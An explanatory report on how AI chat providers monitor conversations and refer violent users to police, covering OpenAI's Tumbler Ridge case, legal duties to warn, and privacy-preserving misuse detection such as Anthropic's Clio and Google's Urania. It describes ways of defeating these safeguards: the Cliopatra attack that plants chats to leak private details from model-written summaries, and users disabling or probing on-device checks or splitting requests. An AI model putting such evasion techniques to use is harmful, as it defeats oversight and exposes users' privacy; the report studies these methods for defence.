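OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That part of the defence is harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had read the user's messages and debated what to do.

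### How the threshold moved

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI briefly described its rule. The company might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

By the time O'Leary wrote to the minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would tell the police. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it had banned in June. The policy OpenAI published that April takes the same approach and commits the company to notifying the police whenever it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

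OpenAI's revised rule still includes the word "imminent", although the company now says the rule would cover a user who attacked eight months later. Reviewers must therefore be reading "imminent" quite loosely. That may be sensible, but it makes the published rule a poor guide to what gets a user reported.

OpenAI seems to have started the change before the shooting, because O’Leary dates its work with outside experts to "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force by January, the company already had a closed case that met them. A provider that loosens its criteria could use the new ones to review serious cases it recently closed. It would have to reread some flagged conversations, but it would not have to search other users' conversations.

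Dropping the requirement for a target, means and time also makes sense because fiction often includes all three and a real attacker may mention none. The novelist's conversations, for example, name a victim, a poison and the night of the dinner party. But without the requirement, reviewers have to judge whether the user intends harm, and they will sometimes report a harmless user or miss a dangerous one.

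### Why OpenAI treated self-harm differently

In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Its April 2026 policy still mentions police referrals only for harm to others. ChatGPT gives users at risk of suicide local crisis lines and suggests they contact a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI also announced a feature that lets an adult user choose someone for the company to notify if the user may need support.

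There are good reasons for the difference. A suicidal person may stop talking if she expects the police to come, and the conversation may be the only place where she has mentioned her suicidal thoughts. Police visits can also put the person in danger. In 2020 an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during a wellness check requested by someone who was worried about her.

However, the two kinds of danger often occur together. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a history of self-harm and killed herself after killing eight other people. A reviewer who classifies a conversation as a suicide risk and chooses the gentler response could miss a threat to a family or a school.

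Telling a parent is sometimes better than telling the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). The Tumbler Ridge shooter was young enough when OpenAI banned her that her mother could have received such an alert, if they had linked their accounts. A parent can lock up a gun the same evening, without a criminal investigation. But alerting a parent would be a bad idea if the parent is abusive or is the person the teenager is threatening.

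### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It has published no earlier total, but it typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and staff at one meeting pushed for more, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate is now roughly 27 to 53 times what it was. User growth can explain only a small part of the increase.

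OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support. But Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats to particular people, or how many led to an arrest.

One story was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

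If those 54 days were continuous, his detention began around 20 June. The referral would then have come before July, so it wouldn't be one of the 200 referrals OpenAI used it to illustrate.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the replies can change what a user's words mean. Suppose a man types "then he should do it while the boy is asleep". He could be plotting a story if ChatGPT had just asked him how the next scene should go, or describing a crime he intends to commit if it had asked about his plans. The replies might equally have made the farmer look worse, but a detective needs them in either case to interpret the exchange, and OpenAI presumably had them.

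The case also shows that a count of arrests would be a weak measure of success, because it would include the farmer's arrest whether or not he was serious. If he was, the referral may have saved a child's life. If he wasn't, he spent nearly eight weeks in custody and cannot see his son because of something he typed to a chatbot.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It has not committed to publishing what happened after its referrals to police. It would not always know, since police often share very little with people who send tips, but it could ask the agencies and publish how many replied.

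### What Anthropic and Google tell users

OpenAI has published a more specific test for referring violent users to the police than Anthropic or Google appears to have. Under Google's general policy on government requests, the company may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. The policy's examples include bomb threats, school shootings, kidnappings and suicide prevention, but it mainly concerns emergencies in which an agency has already asked for information.

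Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company disclose conversations to third parties, including regulators, as Judge Rakoff noted in the *Heppner* case. A permission this general gives users little idea of how dangerous someone must seem before the company would disclose their conversations.

These differences matter because users can change services, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter said she would. A ban at one company may just move a dangerous user to another company whose staff know nothing about that user. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides, and urged the companies to take immediate action (Foushee and Thompson, 2026).

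### What American law requires

US federal law treats a threat of violence very differently from an illegal image.

| Situation | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| A provider finds an apparent threat to someone's life | It may tell the authorities but does not have to |
| A provider finds apparent child sexual abuse material | It must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) |
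| A provider has not looked for either | No general duty to look |
| A therapist in California hears a serious threat against an identifiable person | The therapist must take reasonable steps to protect that person |

The permission in the first row comes from the Stored Communications Act, if that act covers chatbots at all. A provider may disclose messages to a government body without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It may disclose only messages that relate to the emergency.

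The act's definition of a government body covers only American ones, which may be why the report about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canadian ministers that it would set up direct contacts with Canada's police. Direct contacts could save time in an emergency, but if the act applies, OpenAI may need another legal basis for sending message contents abroad.

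Congress has, however, made reports of child sexual abuse material compulsory. A provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, and the largest providers risk fines of up to $1 million for repeated, deliberate failures. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. The law does not require providers to search for the material. A similar duty to report planned violence would have a much vaguer trigger, since an intention is harder to recognise than an illegal image.

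### Would a therapist have had to warn someone?

The duty OpenAI denies having comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

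In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. The psychologist in the case had told the police, but this did not protect the victim, which shows that a referral does not always prevent violence.

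The therapist's duty may not carry over to AI companies, partly because it depends on a relationship. A therapist treats one patient at a time, asks questions, and is trained to judge the answers. OpenAI has more than a billion users and does not meet them, and no established professional standard defines what its reviewers should have noticed.

The second reason is that the duty normally requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court held that a county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and who killed one within a day of his release. If the Tumbler Ridge user described shootings without saying whom she wanted to shoot, OpenAI can argue that even a therapist would have had nobody to warn.

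British Columbia's law might be less favourable on that point. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from Vancouver, a man told a psychiatrist of his plan to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in one part of the city. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the danger to this group was clear, serious and imminent enough to override even lawyer-client privilege. So a group could count as the target, and the danger could be imminent without a set date. But the court did not decide whether the psychiatrist had to disclose the plan, only whether he could.

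The plaintiffs' best answer to the objection about relationships is that OpenAI's position changed when its staff read the messages. A company can't be expected to know what a billion people intend, but about a dozen employees had considered one question about one user. A duty that begins only after a person has reviewed a case would be narrow enough for companies to manage.

Unfortunately, this duty would also give companies a reason to review fewer cases, because a company that never lets staff read violent conversations would never acquire it. Courts could close this loophole by asking what a careful company would have noticed, but that would push every provider to scan more conversations and have staff read more of them.

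### Why a duty to scan could backfire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution creates a further problem for any law that makes companies search prompts. It restrains only the government, so OpenAI can scan its own service without a warrant. But if a company searches on the government's behalf, courts treat it as the government's agent, and the amendment applies.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. The rules required some tests and left others up to the railway. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

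A law requiring AI companies to scan every prompt for violent plans would be much closer to the compulsory tests. A defendant could argue that the state had searched his messages, along with everyone else's, without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. After *Chatrie*, he would also have a better chance of persuading a court that the messages were private. If he won, prosecutors might be unable to use the messages, or evidence they led to, at his trial, even if the police had stopped the attack.

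*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how this works with child abuse reports. AOL's software matched one of the four images in Ackerman's e-mail to a known illegal image. AOL sent the e-mail to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by future Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government body or agent and that opening the e-mail went beyond AOL's search. Ackerman's conviction still survived because of the good-faith exception.

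In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled against the police because an officer had opened images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. The court in *United States v. Miller* (2020) ruled for the police on similar facts, reasoning that a hash match made it almost certain what the files contained. A classifier's score for a conversation provides far less certainty.

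Under this case law, police may need a warrant to open a conversation that a provider's software flagged and the provider forwarded unread, but they can usually look at the same messages without one if employees read them first. This gives companies a reason to have staff read more of what users write, which leaves users with less privacy.

A duty to report only what a company has already found is easier to defend in court than a duty to search. Courts have generally held that a provider that scans for its own reasons does not become a government agent just because the law makes it report the results, so it matters that the child abuse statute leaves searching voluntary. A legislature could copy that arrangement for violence, though heavy penalties for missing a case might resemble the encouragement in *Skinner*.

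### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

Canadian politicians have been the most vocal supporters of new rules. Eby has said companies should not decide on their own whether to report such concerns. When British Columbia sued OpenAI, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, called for "strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, makes the fullest argument for a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat, but AI companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. Giansante considers this gap a better target for legislation than under-16s' access to AI tools, which the local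 chambers of commerce propose to ban, since a ban would not specify what companies should do when they detect a danger and would not have applied to a 17-year-old.

The comparison with banks also shows the risk of over-reporting. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report suspicious activity, but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. If AI companies had the same incentives, they would report huge numbers of innocent users to the police, such as novelists and angry teenagers, and the police could miss a report about a real attacker. The law also generally forbids banks to tell customers about these reports, so mistaken ones are hard to correct.

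Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed another arrangement, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. This would take the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect, and the experts could learn from cases at several providers. But more people would read users' conversations before anyone had established a danger. If the experts worked for a government, the state would have those conversations before anyone decided whether the police should know.

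In the United States, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, has criticised letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. The court order British Columbia has requested could impose a similar requirement on OpenAI alone, without a new statute.

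The European Union already has a reporting duty that lawmakers elsewhere could study. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, which avoids the worst problem with compulsory scanning. It is unclear how far the reporting duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

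### Would more reports save lives?

Supporters of more reporting argue that an unnecessary police visit, though frightening and sometimes humiliating, does less harm than missing an attacker who may kill several children. Police can also check things that a company can't, such as a person's history or access to guns, so a company does not need to be sure before it reports someone. Tumbler Ridge supports this argument because police already knew a good deal about the shooter.

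Opponents reply that police visits are not always so mild. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody. Armed police responded to a case involving a ChatGPT user in Strasbourg, and when officers arrive expecting a killer, a confused or psychotic person may react in a way that gets them shot. People with intrusive thoughts of violence, a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, are especially at risk. They may describe in detail violence that horrifies them and that they have no wish to commit. If they learn that a chatbot might report them, some will stop looking for help.

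The disagreement is partly about what share of referrals prevent a killing, a figure nobody has published. Most people would accept nineteen unnecessary police visits to stop one killing, but far fewer would accept 1,999. Because planned attacks are so rare among a billion users, the share could easily be low unless reviewers are very selective. OpenAI made 200 referrals in three months, which suggests that it is selective but doesn't show whether it chose the right people.

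On the available evidence, OpenAI was right to stop requiring a stated target, means and time before reporting a user to the police. The old rule would have excluded many dangerous people who don't give those details. The evidence doesn't support going much further and reporting anyone who dwells on violence. Reviewers should look for signs that connect the conversation to the user's real life, such as a named classmate, a gun in the house, or questions about when a building is empty. Some of these signs can also appear when a novelist is working on a book, so reviewers should read enough of the surrounding conversation to tell whether the user is writing fiction.

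The contents of a report to the police matter almost as much as the decision to make one. When the librarian in Oneonta found a threat against President Reagan in a returned book, she reported the danger at once but withheld the borrower's name until she had a subpoena. Withholding the name wouldn't work for an urgent threat in a chat, because the police need to know whom to visit. But a provider could send the user's name and the threatening exchange, including the chatbot's replies, and withhold the rest of the account until a judge approves a warrant. The police could then assess the threat without receiving, for example, two years of the user's questions about her marriage and health.

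## Can misuse be caught while exposing less of what people ask?

Providers can catch some kinds of misuse while storing far less text and showing staff almost none of it. Misuse that unfolds slowly is harder to detect this way, and nobody can stop a particular person without some way of tracing the misuse to them.

Six designs reduce exposure, and each has its own blind spot.

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Misuse it can no longer see |
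|---|---|---|
| Blocking with nothing stored | The prompt, from anyone who looks later | Repeated attempts, and projects split into harmless-looking parts |
| Keeping only scores or flagged excerpts | Most of the text, from staff, thieves and courts | Misuse that no classifier could recognise at the time |
| Separating identity from content | The user's name, from reviewers | Threats that make sense only to someone who knows who is writing |
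| Checks on the user's own device | Whatever passes the check, from the provider | Patterns across users, and anyone who disables the check |
| Confidential computing | The prompt, from the company running the computers | Anything the sealed software has no instructions to report |
| Verified access | Nothing, but it spares professionals many flags | Misuse by vetted people, or by thieves using their accounts |

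### Storing less

The design that keeps the least data works like a library's internet filter. A classifier checks the prompt, the system answers or refuses, and the software deletes everything. No employee can read a novelist's question about poison afterwards, and no court can order the provider to produce it. But someone can send 200 variations of a forbidden request, and the system will check each one with no record of the others. A provider could partly address this by counting each account's refusals and erasing the count after a day. That would reveal a burst of attempts without storing the prompts, but it wouldn't catch a project that takes a month.

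A provider that keeps only the scores a classifier gives to prompts, and not the prompts themselves, can look further back in an account's history. For example, it might store a prompt's date and its violence score of 0.7, and notice when the account's scores climb. But it can't run a better classifier on deleted text or check a score that a user disputes. Keeping flagged excerpts solves these problems only if the excerpts include enough of the surrounding conversation.

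### Hiding the name until a threshold

A provider can store conversations under random codes and keep the list that links codes to accounts in a separate system, run by different staff. A reviewer reads the text first and asks for the name only if the text justifies it. This fails when people identify themselves in what they write, as some did in AOL's search logs.

Encryption can make the separation much harder to break. In August 2021 Apple announced a system for checking photographs that users were about to upload to its iCloud service. The phone would compare each photograph with fingerprints of known child abuse images and attach an encrypted record of the result. Each match contained one piece of a key, and Apple could assemble the key only after about 30 matches, much as a straight line can be drawn only once two of its points are known. Until then, Apple could not tell which photographs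 had matched. Once it had the key, staff would have looked at the matching photographs.

Critics objected that a government could press Apple to add other images, such as political ones, to the list. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

A threshold like Apple's would work less well for prompts. False matches between photographs are rare and mostly unrelated to one another, so an innocent person is very unlikely to collect 30. A text classifier repeatedly flags the same innocent people by mistake, so a crime novelist could easily reach 30 flags in a month. Meanwhile, a poisoner who asks two careful questions would stay below the threshold and remain anonymous.

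### Checking where the provider cannot look

Software on the user's phone or computer could check a prompt before it is sent. With an ordinary chatbot this hides little, because the prompt still has to reach the provider's computers to get an answer. It protects privacy more when the AI model runs on the device itself. But an attacker who controls the device can remove the check, or test wordings against it in private until one passes. The software also has no access to activity on other accounts, so it cannot detect a scammer using 40 of them.

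Confidential computing moves the check to hardware that its operator can't read. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted even from the administrators of the machine. A private chatbot could use one as follows:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the sealed area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
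2. The user's device compares this fingerprint with one that the provider has published. This step is called attestation.
3. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can open it.
4. The software inside answers the prompt, runs its classifiers and erases the text.

Apple has run some of its AI features on broadly similar principles since 2024, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing has a similar aim.

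This arrangement protects users from curious employees and most thieves, but it does not limit what the sealed software may examine, which could include a year of someone's conversations. The rule that determines what leaves the sealed area is therefore the important one. Attestation lets outsiders check that rule if the provider publishes the code, but they would still have to trust the classifier, since publishing it would help attackers practise against it. Security researchers have also extracted secrets from such chips several times, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, which the company that runs the data centre is well placed to do.

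If sealed software did the monitoring, investigators could no longer follow a hunch. OpenAI's staff learned that the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi had gone ahead by comparing two requests made weeks apart. The software would have reported that connection only if someone had programmed it in advance to look for it.

### Letting professionals identify themselves

Under verified access, some users give up privacy at the start. A toxicologist, for example, proves who she is and where she works, and the provider relaxes its classifiers for her. She gets fewer refusals, and staff have fewer reasons to read her messages. Anthropic wants this kind of vetting for its strongest biology tools.

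The design suits subjects in which a small, licensed group has most of the legitimate need. A provider that required credentials for every question about poison would turn away novelists and worried dog owners, though no public library requires credentials to read a toxicology handbook. Credentials are also weak evidence of a person's intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and that scientist would have passed almost any professional check.

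### Clio, a summary of a million conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. **Extract features.** A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, with instructions to leave out private details.
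2. **Cluster.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. **Drop small clusters.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
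5. **Audit.** Another prompted model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

The novelist's month of research might end up in a cluster titled "help with plotting crime fiction". An analyst would see the cluster's title and size but none of what she wrote.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set, about subjects such as drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive about such material, both when generating the test and when sorting it. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

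They also measured how much private information remained after each step. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained something that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and the auditing model found no such information in the final descriptions.

Clio helped Anthropic find a spam operation in which no single conversation broke the rules. It revealed a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on one topic. Investigators found that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had been wrongly flagging job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Correcting such errors also spares innocent users from human review.

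When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final audit. It can also trace the results to individual accounts, although only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Anthropic says on its help page that Clio never analyses "any specific individual or customer's behavior", which is a fair description of the research runs but not of the enforcement runs.

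The change was probably unavoidable. A cluster too small to publish may be the one that matters, and a cluster's title doesn't identify which accounts to ban for running a spam network. Even with the change, Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't be relied on to find a single case of extreme misuse. It looks for things that many conversations have in common, so one person asking about poisons in order to kill someone would go unnoticed among people writing crime fiction.

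### What leaked from the summaries

Clio's research runs rely on language models following instructions to leave out private details. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an outsider can defeat those instructions. The attacker adds conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together and the published description of the group repeats something from the target's chat.

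The researchers attacked a copy they had built of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They generated 100 medical chats from invented patients and placed each among 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

The results depended heavily on which language models ran the copy. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker gave a confident answer for 65% of patients and was right 98% of the time. With Claude models, which Clio itself uses, the attacker gave a confident answer for 17% of patients and was never wrong. An attacker who guessed for every patient was right for 39% of them, compared with 22% for someone who guessed from the known facts alone.

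Patients were better protected when the set of conversations was larger. Among 100,000 conversations, with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked for 2% of patients. Those answers were still all correct, so the attack completely exposed a few people even though most lost no privacy.

The auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions, across the four families of models, that revealed a patient's disease. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, often on the grounds that an age, a gender and an illness were generic details because no name appeared. The 2024 finding that no private information remained deserves less confidence, since it came from the same kind of auditor.

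Anthropic considers the attack impractical. In 2026, after renaming the tool Anthropic Insights, it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR study about 250,000 conversations each, and published the resulting clusters. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters and failed. Staff had also checked every cluster by hand. The company argues that attackers would not know when to plant conversations, because it announces a sample's dates only afterwards, and that random sampling would exclude most planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not include planting conversations, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance.

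Sampling is the stronger part of Anthropic's defence. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 and drops clusters smaller than 50. An attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample alongside the target's conversation, which would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled. The attacker can't improve that chance. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which should help more against someone who only reads the results than against someone who can plant more chats.

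### Adding noise on purpose

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a language model's good behaviour. It adds random noise to results, so that including or removing any one record barely changes what anyone could learn from them. Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E:

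Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can make any result at most about 10% more likely. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where this guarantee fails.

Suppose 4,000 conversations in a month concern poisons in fiction. With ε = 0.1, the provider would typically add or subtract about 10 and might publish 4,007. The figure would still be useful, and even someone who knew about all the other conversations could not tell whether the novelist's was among them. If only three people had asked about some rare toxin, the same amount of noise would make the published count too inaccurate to use.

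In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chat summaries at Google. Their system adds noise when it forms clusters, measures their sizes and counts keywords. It takes at most five keywords from each conversation, chosen from a prepared list of about 200. The language model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it cannot copy private sentences from them.

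The researchers compared Urania with a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. At its weakest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At its strongest, it captured 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting was not very strict, because its privacy budgets add up to about 5, which in the worst case lets one conversation make a result almost 150 times more likely. A language model acting as judge chose Urania's descriptions in most comparisons, but it gave both systems very low scores.

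Google has since used Urania with a far stricter privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They kept the total budget at or below 0.04, so one conversation could change the likelihood of any result by only about 4%, and still obtained roughly 800 clusters. Random sampling from Gemini's large traffic presumably helped, because any given conversation was probably not in the sample. The study looked for broad patterns, such as how marketers and teachers phrase their requests, and noise obscures these much less than it obscures rare misuse.

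Urania's guarantee covers each conversation, not each person. If Google's sample included 50 of the novelist's chats, their combined privacy budget would be 50 × 0.04, or 2, and her chats could make a result about seven times as likely as it would be without them.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With a privacy budget of 25, much looser than anyone should use in practice, the attacker's confident answers were right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the model. In the same test against Clio, they were right 100% of the time. With a budget of 50, the attack on Urania also reached 100% against one family of models.

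Differential privacy protects people by ensuring that no one person's conversations noticeably change the published results, so it cannot be used to catch a single poisoner. A provider could learn from such a system that questions about a certain scam had doubled in a week, and train a classifier to block them, but it could not use the system to identify which accounts to close.

### Removing details before the prompt leaves

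Several tools can also keep users' private details from reaching the provider. McMurray and Tirmazi's *Whistledown* (2025) describes one that their company, Dorcha, built to run on the user's device. If a user complains about her colleague Mary, the tool changes the name to Lily before the message reaches the chatbot, then changes it back in the reply.

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder method that needs no list of what counts as private. It replaces letters at random throughout the prompt. A language model can usually work out a damaged common word from its context, but a rare name is lost. In one example, the model restored "correspondence" but turned "Harlan" into "Halld". The name of a rare poison might be lost too, which would spoil the novelist's answer and could let the prompt slip past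 a classifier.

Prompts often contain far more personal detail than the answer requires. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a search for the least revealing version of each prompt that still produced an equally good answer. For everyday requests to GPT-5, 85.7% of the sensitive details could be deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer, for example by changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S." For the smallest model tested, 69.7% of the details had to stay unchanged. Finding the best version took repeated trials, and models that had only one attempt tended to reveal too much.

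The right edit also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that when users wanted help with a practical task, replacing a health detail with an invented one harmed the answer much more than deleting it. If a tool changed the name of a patient's antidepressant in her prompt to that of a different drug, she could get dangerous advice.

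These tools protect well against disclosure. If a name never reaches the provider, a contractor can't read it there and a divorce lawyer can't subpoena it. But the tools protect third parties more than the user, because the prompt still comes from her account.

Tools that replace personal details in prompts can also remove what reviewers look for when assessing threats, such as a classmate's name or a real address. They can hide repeat misuse too. Whistledown keeps each false name consistent only within a session, so a stalker who asked about one woman in ten sessions could seem to be asking about ten women. A tool could instead give each name a permanent code, using a secret kept on the user's device. The provider would then see that all ten sessions concerned the same person without learning who she was, though a determined stalker could turn the tool off.

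### Who should hold the key?

A provider can see which kinds of misuse are growing from clusters and noisy counts. To act against one user, somebody must be able to connect a suspicious conversation with the person who wrote it. But most enforcement doesn't require a name. Software can refuse a prompt without knowing who sent it, and it can close an account using only the account's code. The provider needs a real identity mainly when it wants to warn the police or a possible victim.

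Those cases are rare. At OpenAI's recent rate of police referrals, there would be two or three requests a day to reveal a name, few enough for people to consider each one properly.

At present, the provider normally holds the only key linking prompts to users' identities, so it can act quickly when someone's life is in immediate danger. But the company can also identify users for weaker reasons, a court can order it to do so, and executives worried about publicity can decline to, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege OpenAI's did. Giving the key to a government would be worse, because the state could identify people from their questions without having to persuade anyone. Letting customers hold their own keys, as OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed for businesses, would not help people with ordinary accounts.

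Dividing the key seems better than any of these. Secret sharing would let the provider's safety staff hold one part and an independent body the other, so that neither could reveal a name alone. The independent body would need someone on duty at all hours, and the provider would need an emergency override that automatically notified that body. But another person would read some private conversations, and a judge could still order both holders to cooperate. No large AI provider appears to have tried this with consumer chats, so nobody knows how much it would delay the response to a real emergency.

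If a classifier flagged the novelist, a reviewer would see a question about poison from an account identified only by a code, and might be alarmed enough to request her identity. The second keyholder, reading the same conversation afresh, would see the chapter headings and refuse the request, so neither would learn who she was.
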